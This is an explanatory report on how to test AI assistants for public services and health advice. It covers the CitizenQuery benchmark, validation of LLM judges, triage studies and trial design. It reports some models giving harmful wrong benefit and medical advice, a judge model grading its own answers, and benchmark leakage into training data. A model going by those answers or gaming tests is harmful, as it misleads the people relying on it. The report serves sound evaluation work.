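The largest public test of questions about government services comes from the Open Data Institute and its partners. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website. A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, wrote nine questions per page, each with a reference answer. After the researchers removed faulty output, 22,066 question-and-answer pairs remained.

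Each question comes from an invented person with a given age, education, digital literacy, occupation, income and UK nation. The researchers modelled the wording on posts in online forums, mainly Reddit, to make it lifelike. The questions cover all 16 subject areas on the site's home page, and most are about how to do something. Three people checked the same 100 pairs twice, and the researchers adjusted Qwen's instructions in response.

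#### How the answers were scored

A small program first removed replies that declined to answer. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then split each remaining reply into claims and checked them against the reference answer. The researchers did not use the gov.uk page itself as the reference, because one page often contains rules for many kinds of people and Llama would have had to work out which applied. Using the reference answer makes checking easier, but any mistake Qwen made in reading the page carries over into that answer.

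The score is again an F1, this time calculated for each reply:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the reply

recall = supported claims / facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Recall can miss the omissions it is meant to penalise, because it counts supported claims without checking which facts they cover. Suppose the reference for the Heating Grant contains four facts: she meets the minimum age of 66, she meets the savings limit of £12,000, care-home residents are excluded, and the deadline is 31 January. A reply might state that the minimum age is 66, she is old enough, the savings limit is £12,000 and her savings are below it. All four claims have support, so precision and recall are both 1, and the reply gets a perfect score even though it doesn't mention care homes or the deadline.

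#### What the researchers found

The researchers tested eleven models without web search. Seven answered 7,355 questions each, and the four ChatGPT models answered 500. They repeated the test after showing each model three example answers.

| Model | Mean F1 | Median F1 | Mean F1 with examples | Declined | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.863 | 0.38% | 16.6 |
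| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.840 | 0.16% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.797 | 0.71% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.829 | 0.923 | 0.860 | 0.00% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.803 | 0.80% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.820 | 0.20% | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.810 | 0.960 | 0.780 | 0.20% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.797 | 0.933 | 0.754 | 0.22% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.787 | 0.938 | 0.800 | 0.60% | 7.5 |
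| ChatGPT 4o | 0.786 | 0.927 | 0.797 | 0.40% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 0.799 | 1.37% | 5.7 |

Every column except the examples column comes from the first test. "Extra claims" means how many more claims the reply contains than there are facts in the reference.

The median score is higher than the mean for every model because most answers score well and a minority score very badly. ChatGPT o3 has the highest median but only a middling mean, since its scores vary almost twice as widely as Claude's. This minority of bad answers matters more for a public service than the typical answer does. Users cannot tell whether the answer they have received is good or bad, and Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that quality varied most on specialised and less common questions.

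Some of the bad answers would have harmed people who acted on them. The Open Data Institute reports that GPT-OSS-20B told someone raising an orphaned child that Guardian's Allowance was only for guardians of a child who had died. Llama 3.1 8B said that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate required a court order. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. It also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines the deadline.

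The models almost never declined to answer. The program that detects refusals wrongly flags about 1 valid answer in 150, so apart from Kimi K2's 1.37%, the refusal rates in the table are hard to distinguish from zero. Every model also gave some very bad answers, so they were evidently answering questions that they should have declined or referred elsewhere.

When models were given examples, the mean score fell for six and rose for five, so the effect is less clear than the Open Data Institute suggested when it announced that examples made models less accurate. The mean fell for five of the six models whose answers became shorter. This is a reason to re-test a service after telling it to be concise, because the service may leave out correct information along with the padding.

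The high scores also deserve some suspicion. Claude's replies contain on average 16.6 more claims than the reference. If a reference has 12 facts, a reply of that length has about 29 claims, and a score of 0.87 requires at least 22 of them to be supported by those 12 facts. Claude may have repeated itself, and Majithia and colleagues saw repetition in its longest replies, but a lenient judge would produce the same numbers. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the models being tested, so it scored its own answers.

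The main limitation for an operator is that the models answered from memory, so the results are relevant to someone who asks a general assistant about benefits with web search off. An assistant that retrieves the agency's current pages could do much better, but might not if its search is poor.

### Validating an LLM judge

Majithia and colleagues compared their judge with people on a sample of 100 outputs and report strong agreement, but that is too little information to correct the judge's scores. A correction requires the share of real errors that the judge catches and the share of correct answers that it passes. To measure these, experts mark a sample of the service's own answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the operator compares the two sets of marks.

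Suppose the judge flags 8% of a service's answers as wrong. In validation it caught 80% of real errors and passed 97% of correct answers. If the true error rate is e, the flags consist of real errors that the judge catches and correct answers that it flags by mistake:

0.08 = 0.80e + 0.03(1 − e).

Solving for e gives

e = (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.77 ≈ 6.5%.

Among 1,000 answers, about 65 are wrong, and the judge catches 52 of them. It also flags 28 of the 935 correct answers, for 80 flags in total. Counting flags gives an error rate of 8%, close to the actual 6.5%, but about a third of the flagged answers are correct and 13 wrong answers are missed.

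The corrected error rate depends on the accuracy of both validation figures. If the judge passes 99% of correct answers instead of 97%, the corrected rate is 8.9%, and at 95% it is 4%. An error in the catch rate matters less here. If the experts' sample contained 50 wrong answers and the judge caught 40, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%, which would put the error rate between 5.8% and 7.8%. But to find 50 wrong answers at random, the experts would have to mark about 770. The operator can save time by adding known wrong answers to the sample, provided they resemble the mistakes the service actually makes.

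#### How good are judges in practice?

Cheng and colleagues compared several judges for FACTS Grounding with human ratings of 320 answers. Their published percentages imply that 68 of these answers were ungrounded. The first three rows below show the judges from the original 2024 test, and the last two show their replacements, which also received revised instructions.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers passed |
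|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 10 of 68 | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 20 of 68 | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 19 of 68 | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 33 of 68 | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 46 of 68 | 73% |

As a judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people most often but caught the fewest ungrounded answers. Agreement is misleading when most answers are good, and here a judge that passed every answer would have agreed with people 79% of the time. If a supplier says only that its judge "agrees with experts 80% of the time", the judge may still miss almost all the bad answers.

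The current judges are better, but they still pass many ungrounded answers and fail many grounded ones. If their error rates were the same on the leaderboard, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only about 78%, the average of 83% and 73%. The leading score of 74.2% would then be close to the maximum, and it would be wrong to conclude that a quarter of the best model's answers are ungrounded. But the error rates can't be the same for every model. A model with no grounded answers would score about 42%, and two models scored lower, perhaps because their replies also failed the check for vagueness.

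The correction stops working when serious errors are rare. If 1 answer in 10,000 contains a serious error, a judge that passes 97% of correct answers will wrongly flag about 300 for each serious error it could catch, and a small change in that 97% will affect the result more than the serious errors do. The judge can still select answers for people to check. With a judge that catches 80% of errors, the 1 in 10,000 claim requires 37,500 clean answers, of which the judge would flag about 1,125. People could check those in about 94 hours, instead of the 2,500 needed to grade 30,000 answers by hand. This works only if the judge catches 80% of serious errors specifically, including omissions, so experts must validate it on those.

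### Leaks, faulty answer keys and style

Test questions that appear online can end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce the answers without being any better at similar questions. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. The FACTS suite and CitizenQuery-UK keep some questions private for this reason. An operator should do the same and write new questions after each rule change, since existing models cannot have been trained on them.

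The answer key may also be wrong. Haas and colleagues checked the sources for 1,218 of the SimpleQA questions and removed 145 because the sources conflicted, the question was ambiguous or the answer fell outside a reasonable margin. They then specified acceptable ranges for numerical answers. These steps raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 54.0 to 58.4 without any change to the model. A language model wrote the entire answer key for CitizenQuery-UK. Even if the three reviewers had found no mistakes in their 100 pairs, by the rule of three the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or more than 600 faulty reference answers. Majithia and colleagues also expect their key to go out of date almost immediately because government rules change.

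Judges can respond to style as well as content. Haas and colleagues had a judge mark the same replies ten times, then read the replies on which its verdicts varied most. The judge struggled with replies that added extra information, gave approximate numbers or hedged. A judge may also accept a fluent, confident reply where it would reject an awkward one. Splitting an answer into claims reduces this influence, because the judge no longer sees the surrounding prose. To measure what remains, an operator can have an editor rewrite some wrong answers in polished prose and some correct ones clumsily, without changing the facts. The operator can then check whether the verdicts change.

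### Questions that the public does not ask

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks in general. For someone assessing a public service, the biggest problem may be the choice of questions. SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric kept questions that other models had got wrong, so that the tests would remain difficult. If a model scores 79% on such a test, its error rate with the public could be much lower than 21%, or higher if users ask about local rules that appear on few web pages.

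The FACTS benchmarks also leave out much of what causes trouble in public services. FACTS Parametric contains only facts that are fixed or tied to a stated date, and human raters removed questions from FACTS Search if the answer seemed likely to change within five years. This keeps the answer key valid, but it excludes questions like the one about the savings limit that rose last April. FACTS Grounding avoids tasks that need expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning, but deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit often needs all three.

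CitizenQuery-UK is closer to real use, but each of its questions comes from a single page, and real problems often involve several. A woman whose husband has just moved into a care home may need to know about the Heating Grant, her council tax and his pension all at once, and may not know which of these to ask about. At the launch event, Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said that trustworthiness needs evaluating from the perspective of the person relying on the information, Computer Weekly reports. A public benchmark can help an operator reject a weak model early, but it cannot replace testing on a sample of real users' questions.

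## Testing with realistic questions and real users

A benchmark test ends with the model's reply, even when the questions come from real users. The outcome for the woman with £11,000 in savings also depends on whether she mentioned the relevant facts, how she understood the reply and what she did about it. Researchers have studied these steps most closely in health advice, where users can make bad choices even when the model is able to give the right answer.

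### What people did with a chatbot's help

Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine a medical problem at home and decide what to do about it (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Nature Medicine, February 2026). In one of the ten scenarios, participants imagined being a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each case. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before answering) or to a control group that could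 use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses, with at most two from any one person.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models on their own named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%.

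The control group named a relevant condition in a little under half of its responses, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups showed no statistically significant difference in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. A comparison between groups of 600 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight percentage points, so the chatbots may have made these choices better or worse by a smaller amount.

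Bean and colleagues concluded that none of the three models was ready for direct patient care. Their evidence is weaker for the systems people use now, because all three models date from 2024 and the researchers collected the responses between August and October of that year. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. The participants, who came from an online panel and received £2.25 each, were also not ill. Someone with a real and frightening headache might try harder or think less clearly.

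### Where the information was lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost before the model replied and how much afterwards.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
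| In the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Command R+ was the weakest model alone and the strongest in conversation. The differences in the middle row are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't support choosing a model by its score in the top row.

Much of the drop between the first two rows came from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's opening message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Doctors interview their patients because a patient may not know which symptoms matter.

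The models also made mistakes. Two of them gave a correct reply and then added wrong suggestions when the user supplied more detail. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

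The larger loss came between the model mentioning the right condition and the user giving a final answer. On average, the model suggested 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' lists. Users' final answers averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the lists, only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A developer could probably improve the results in the middle row of the table by making the model list more possibilities, but users might then find it even harder to choose.

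These results show that the harm calculation for the Heating Grant was incomplete, because it counted only inaccurate answers that users acted on. Of the million answers a month in that example, 900,000 were accurate. If 1 in 1,000 people who received one misread it and lost the grant, that would add 900 harmful outcomes to the 600 from inaccurate answers. People misread websites and leaflets too, so the operator has to measure this for the comparator as well.

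### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict it

Before releasing a medical chatbot, developers commonly test it on MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 of these questions that covered the same conditions as their scenarios. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's exam score with the results of the people who had used it. The exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons when users were asked to name conditions, and in 26 of 30 when they were asked to choose a course of action. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

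The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results. This is a bigger problem than the scores being too high, because a developer could subtract a constant overstatement. An exam question supplies the relevant facts in medical language and a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't test the participants' tasks of deciding which facts to supply and picking out the important part of a reply.

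Many developers therefore use simulated users, where one language model plays the patient and talks to the model under test. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations using the same scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, better than people did on both measures.

The simulated patients also varied far less in their choices than real people given the same scenario and model. The researchers repeated each combination of model and scenario ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients chose either the right course of action every time or the wrong one every time.

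To see whether simulation at least identified the difficult scenarios, the researchers fitted a line relating the simulated scores to the human ones. A slope of 1 would mean that where simulated patients scored ten points higher, people did too. The slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the course of action, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, where the simulation therefore had no predictive value. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model. Still, a supplier who offers simulated conversations as evidence should first show that they predict the results of real users of the same service.

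### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested how well it judged urgency, and they reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Their most widely repeated result is that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it advised less urgent care than the patient needed. The debate that followed shows how much such a figure depends on the cases and on the form of the answer.

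#### The original test

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms only and another with measurements such as blood results. They presented each of the 60 cases in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, added an obstacle such as lack of insurance, or added a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". This produced 960 responses. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency on a four-step scale: A for staying at home and watching the symptoms, B for an appointment in the coming weeks, C for an appointment within a day or two, and D for going straight to the emergency department.

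In the half of the cases that had a single correct level, ChatGPT Health was right on 93% of the B cases and 77% of the C cases, but on only 35% of the A cases and 48% of the D cases. For minor complaints, it never recommended the emergency department, and its usual mistake was to recommend an ordinary appointment.

The 52% figure comes from 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two illnesses. The system under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses (88%) and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32 (16%). The overall figure is the average of these two rates, so it depends heavily on which emergencies were tested. In a supplementary test of stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the main artery, the system under-triaged in none of 128 responses. Pooling both sets gives a rate of 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% estimates how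 often the system misses emergencies among the public, because neither set of cases reflects how often each emergency occurs.

Some less publicised results are more useful for designing tests. Adding measurements raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, but most people at home have no blood results, so the lower figure is closer to their situation. When two levels were acceptable, a remark from a friend or relative raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none when the message also contained normal test results. Test questions should therefore include irrelevant details and other people's opinions, as real messages do.

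#### The effect of the answer format

The instructions in this test resembled those of an exam. ChatGPT Health had to choose one letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, state its confidence and ask no clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much these instructions contributed to the result. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested the general models behind several consumer assistants.

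In their first experiment, they gave each of five models the same asthma emergency case 50 times, 25 times requiring a lettered choice and 25 times allowing a free answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. With the same change in format, the number of responses recommending emergency care rose from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0 to 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

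The models were still unreliable with natural wording. Across all 17 scenarios in this experiment, accuracy was 63.6% under exam conditions and only 70.1% with messages worded as a patient might word them. The researchers had also used language models to help write these scenarios, and the ketoacidosis case was considerably more obvious than the original.

They therefore ran a second experiment with the 60 original cases and six models, varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately. The last column covers the four cases that the 52% figure came from.

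| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the exam instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

This time free text made the results worse. An earlier version of the paper blamed the exam format for the failures, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues now state that this claim does not hold in general. They still find that the same models, given the same medical facts, can appear to miss 17% or 50% of emergencies depending on the format.

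Part of the reason is how the free-text answers were scored. Two LLM judges had to assign each reply a single letter. The models typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check his glucose, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or he couldn't take one. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges usually recorded a C, which counts as under-triage. Every free-text failure on the four emergency cases was a C. A physician who reviewed two of these replies considered them appropriate and safe.

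The experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored, because the models wrote a new response for each format. The symptoms-only asthma case also remained a problem throughout, and most models chose C even under the original instructions. The reviewing physician didn't think D was the only defensible answer for that patient, who could still speak in full sentences. One physician's opinion does not overturn the judgment of the original panel of three, but it suggests that the dispute is partly about which answer is medically correct.

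#### Replies, and what remains open

OpenAI objected to the original test along similar lines. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company also argued that it built the system for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access at the time. Both points are fair, but OpenAI offered no results from such conversations in either reply.

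Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer to the critique. They had already acknowledged in their paper that requiring the model to answer with a letter excludes hedged advice. They argued that the test was still lenient, because real users describe their symptoms less completely than a doctor would. In their hospital's announcement of the study, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (Mount Sinai, 2026), they said that performance may change with updates and that they would test newer versions.

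The transcripts that Bean and colleagues read partly support both sides. Users left out important facts, as Ramaswamy and colleagues expected. OpenAI's argument depends on users adding those facts later, and some did, but fewer than half of those who had left something out. Models also don't always ask for missing facts. In the second experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of the free-text replies contained a direct question to the patient, while 60% made the advice depend on information the model didn't have.

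Such conditional advice may be medically sound but still confuse the reader. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, warns against long replies that combine self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. When the symptom is vague, it recommends a few targeted questions with a brief safety warning. If the user then reports weakness on one side of the body, the model should send them to emergency care at once, but if they report having skipped a meal and recovered quickly, self-care advice may be enough. A test that treats the first reply as the model's final advice will penalise it for asking these questions.

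Newer models may do better on written cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged high-risk respiratory cases in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50 and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. These rates are much lower than 52%, but the cases and scoring were different. With 50 responses, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

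None of these tests shows whether a person who reads "get seen today, and go to the emergency department if it gets worse" follows that advice. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a comment on both Nature Medicine studies, Ranji, a hospital physician, considers real-world triage the decisive test for such systems and believes that human clinicians still do better at it.

### Trials around real appointments

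In two randomised trials from 2026, people with real medical appointments used a chatbot without a doctor supervising it, but the trials measured very different things.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and July 2025. When patients booked online with participating doctors, the researchers randomly offered half of them a link to a medical chatbot. They then compared the two groups using the hospital's records of 11,666 completed visits. The offer reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and raised the share who had a diagnostic test by 2.7 points from 23%.

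Patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had the offer. If the offer made no difference to patients who ignored it, the whole effect came from those who did use it, and the effect of use is

−4.6 / 0.171 ≈ −27 percentage points for prescriptions, and

2.7 / 0.171 ≈ +16 percentage points for tests.

The conversation logs suggest an explanation. The chatbot attached cautions to about 70% of its mentions of general medicines and about 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. A reviewer checking each reply for accuracy might have found nothing wrong, because warnings about side effects are true and suggesting a test is rarely dangerous. The researchers could see the overall tilt toward tests and away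 from medicines only when they compared what happened to the two groups of patients.

It is uncertain whether the change was good for patients. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, so fewer prescriptions could be an improvement, but Chen and colleagues could not tell which of the missing prescriptions patients needed. They found no sign of worse short-term health, as patients who received the offer were slightly less likely to return within two weeks. Everyone in the trial had already booked a visit, so the trial did not test whether a chatbot leads people to seek care when they should.

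*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot in the Google Health app that helps people prepare for an appointment. It collects background, explains what to expect, suggests questions for the doctor and writes a summary. The control group received a chatbot built on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with only minimal instructions. The analysis covered 866 conversations with 802 American adults between November 2025 and May 2026.

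After the conversation, 74% of respondents in the main group felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57% in the control group. Clinicians who did not know the study's design rated 67% of the main group's conversations as comprehensive, compared with 51% of the control group's. Both chatbots scored above 90% for medical safety. The trial is good evidence that a model does better with instructions that structure the conversation than without them. It can't show that either chatbot is better than a web search or a list on paper, because every group used a chatbot.

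The study also provides little evidence about behaviour. Two weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had raised their prepared topics with the doctor, but only 59 of those who replied had seen one by then. Of these, 33 of 46 in the main group (72%) and 9 of 13 in the control group (69%) had raised the topics.

| Trial | Compared with | Decisions or behaviour | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
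| Bean and colleagues | Whatever people normally use | Course of action chosen in an imagined case | Not a main outcome |
| Chen and colleagues | No offer of the chatbot | Real prescriptions, tests and return visits | Satisfaction and intention to follow advice |
| Tan and colleagues | A chatbot with minimal instructions | Topics raised with the doctor, from 59 people | Preparedness, confidence and satisfaction |

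Users' opinions are a poor substitute for measured results. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between what participants thought of a conversation and how clinicians rated it, so a satisfied user may have received poor advice. In the Chinese trial, patients with chatbot access reported lower satisfaction with their visit and less intention to follow the doctor's advice, but their doctors found them easier to talk to. Only 13% of patients answered the patient survey, and those offered the chatbot answered less often than the others, so the survey is much weaker evidence than the hospital's records.

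### A test design to copy

An operator can combine the strengths of these studies by letting real users ask questions in their own words, over as many turns as they like, and comparing their decisions with a control group's. For the Heating Grant assistant, this trial could run in two stages, the first using invented circumstances so that mistakes cost nobody money.

The operator should recruit people who might need the grant, including carers, people with limited literacy and people who write in a second language. Online panels and app users are easier to reach, but Tan and colleagues warn that their volunteers were probably more comfortable with technology and better informed about health than most patients.

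A written scenario gives participants the right words. If it mentions "savings below the limit", they will type that. The operator can instead give each participant a bank statement showing £11,000, a birth certificate and a letter about a place in a care home, and let them work out what to ask. Some situations should make the participant eligible, some should not, and some should include a detail that matters but is easy to overlook. Several benefits advisers should agree on the right decision for each situation beforehand, and other advisers should check it independently. Where they disagree, the operator can accept more than one decision or leave the situation out.

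Participants should be randomly assigned to use either the assistant or, as a control group, the current website, web search or helpline. Both groups should get the same situations and the same amount of time. The operator should record what the control group used, because some of its members will consult another chatbot.

Participants converse with the exact version the operator intends to release, without special instructions to the model. They can ask follow-up questions, ignore the assistant's questions and stop when they think they know enough.

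At the end, all participants answer the same questions on a short form: would you claim, by what date, and what would you do first? The main result is the share of participants whose decision would get them the right outcome. This avoids the scoring problem in the ChatGPT Health dispute because participants turn the reply into a decision, so nobody has to guess which letter a paragraph of advice stands for. Participants can rate their satisfaction on a separate page.

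The number of participants depends on the claim. Suppose that about 70% of the control group will decide correctly, and the operator wants to show that the assistant's users do at most five percentage points worse. With one decision per person, 95% confidence and an 80% chance of passing if the two groups are really equal, each group needs about

n = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,040 people.

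A smaller trial that finds "no significant difference" does not support this claim, because it might have missed a much larger gap. A trial of 2,080 people is also too small to show that the serious error rate is below 1 in 10,000, so the 30,000 graded answers are still needed. If the operator includes some situations that the assistant is known to get wrong, and corrects the participants afterwards, the trial can measure the share of users who act on a wrong answer, which was the hardest figure to obtain for the harm calculation.

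The operator should then read the conversations that ended in a wrong decision to find where each went wrong. If the user never mentioned the care home, the assistant needs to ask about it. If the assistant had the facts but gave the wrong rule, the fault is in the documents, the search or the model. If it gave the right answer and the user still made the wrong decision, the operator can shorten the reply or put the deadline first, then run the trial again with both wordings. The operator can compare replies with and without sources or warnings in the same way.

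Once the assistant performs well with invented situations, the second stage can use real ones. For a few weeks, the operator offers the assistant to a random half of the people who visit the grant's web page, and the other half get the page as it is. The agency can then use its records to count how many people in each group claimed by 31 January and how many of those claims succeeded. Estimating how many eligible people never claimed would require following up a sample from both groups, because the records alone don't provide that number.

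Low take-up can hide an assistant's effect in such a trial. If only 17% of people use the assistant when offered it, as in the Chinese hospital, a five-point effect among users shrinks to less than one point across the group, and the trial needs about 34 times as many people to detect it as it would with full take-up. Similarly, only 1,656 of the 5,960 people randomised in Google's study went on to start it. The operator can reduce this problem by randomising visitors only after they click "Ask a question", and sending the control group to the existing search page or helpline.

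Nobody can run a trial like this after every update, so for the tests in between, Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripted conversations, in which people write the user's answers in advance. For example, the assistant is told that the woman lives in a care home only if it asks where she lives. Such a test rewards useful questions without relying on a language model to play the user. The operator can base the scripts on the trial's conversations, including the vague openings and misunderstandings, and check whether the scripted scores rank versions of the assistant in the same order as the trial with real users did.

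## Getting the system to decline when it does not know

Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. It is the obvious response when the Heating Grant documents don't settle a question, yet the models in the CitizenQuery-UK test almost never abstained. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer the best-known explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that a model's initial training makes some false statements likely, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing.

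### Where the errors come from

In pretraining, the initial stage, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Their proof turns the model into a judge. Let V be the set of plausible true statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| members. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the statements it has to judge are true ones from the training distribution, and half are false ones picked at random. Then

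error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the judge − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the gap between the share of the model's own output that the judge accepts and the share of the training distribution that it accepts.

The proof adds up the probability that the model places on false statements. Each false statement that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so their combined probability is at least their share of E. The judge also rejects some share of the true statements, and the model's total probability on rejected statements must match that share to within δ. Rejected true statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest falls on false ones. The formula doubles the judge's error rate because that rate is the average of the two shares. For birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong and one is right, |V|/|E| is only 1/364.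 If δ is also small, a judge that is wrong 10% of the time implies a model that is wrong nearly 20% of the time.

The bound assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, and errors in real text should lead the model to make more errors. It also requires a small δ, which Kalai and colleagues expect after pretraining because a model with a large δ could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities. The proof does not depend on the Transformer design or on predicting one word at a time.

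Facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, are the hardest. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays. These errors are expected on birthdays that never appeared in the text, rather than on those the model saw once. The share of facts seen once is a standard estimate, due to Alan Turing, of how often unseen facts will come up. The full theorem subtracts corrections that shrink as the training set grows. With 100 million training examples, they total about two percentage points, so the bound is 18% less δ. With 100,000, they exceed 20 points, so the bound falls below zero and is useless. By the same logic, a model working from memory is more likely to invent the terms of a small local benefit than the state pension age.

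Kalai and colleagues list other causes too. Models copy falsehoods from their training text and do worse on questions unlike those they trained on. Some questions require more computation than any machine can do, and some models are poor at a task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, in ten trials, while a related model, which spelled out the word first, counted reliably.

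### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers argue that no language model can avoid hallucination. Cossio summarises proofs that, for any model a computer can run, one can define the correct answers so that the model gets infinitely many questions wrong. The construction defines each correct answer as something different from the model's output. Cossio concludes that developers should aim to detect and contain hallucinations rather than eliminate them.

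Kalai and colleagues disagree that hallucination is inevitable. They note that a program with a calculator and a database of answers would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Much of this dispute is about definitions. In the proofs that Cossio describes, each question has exactly one correct output, so declining counts as an error, though a public service need not treat it as one. The proofs also give no error rate for any particular set of questions.

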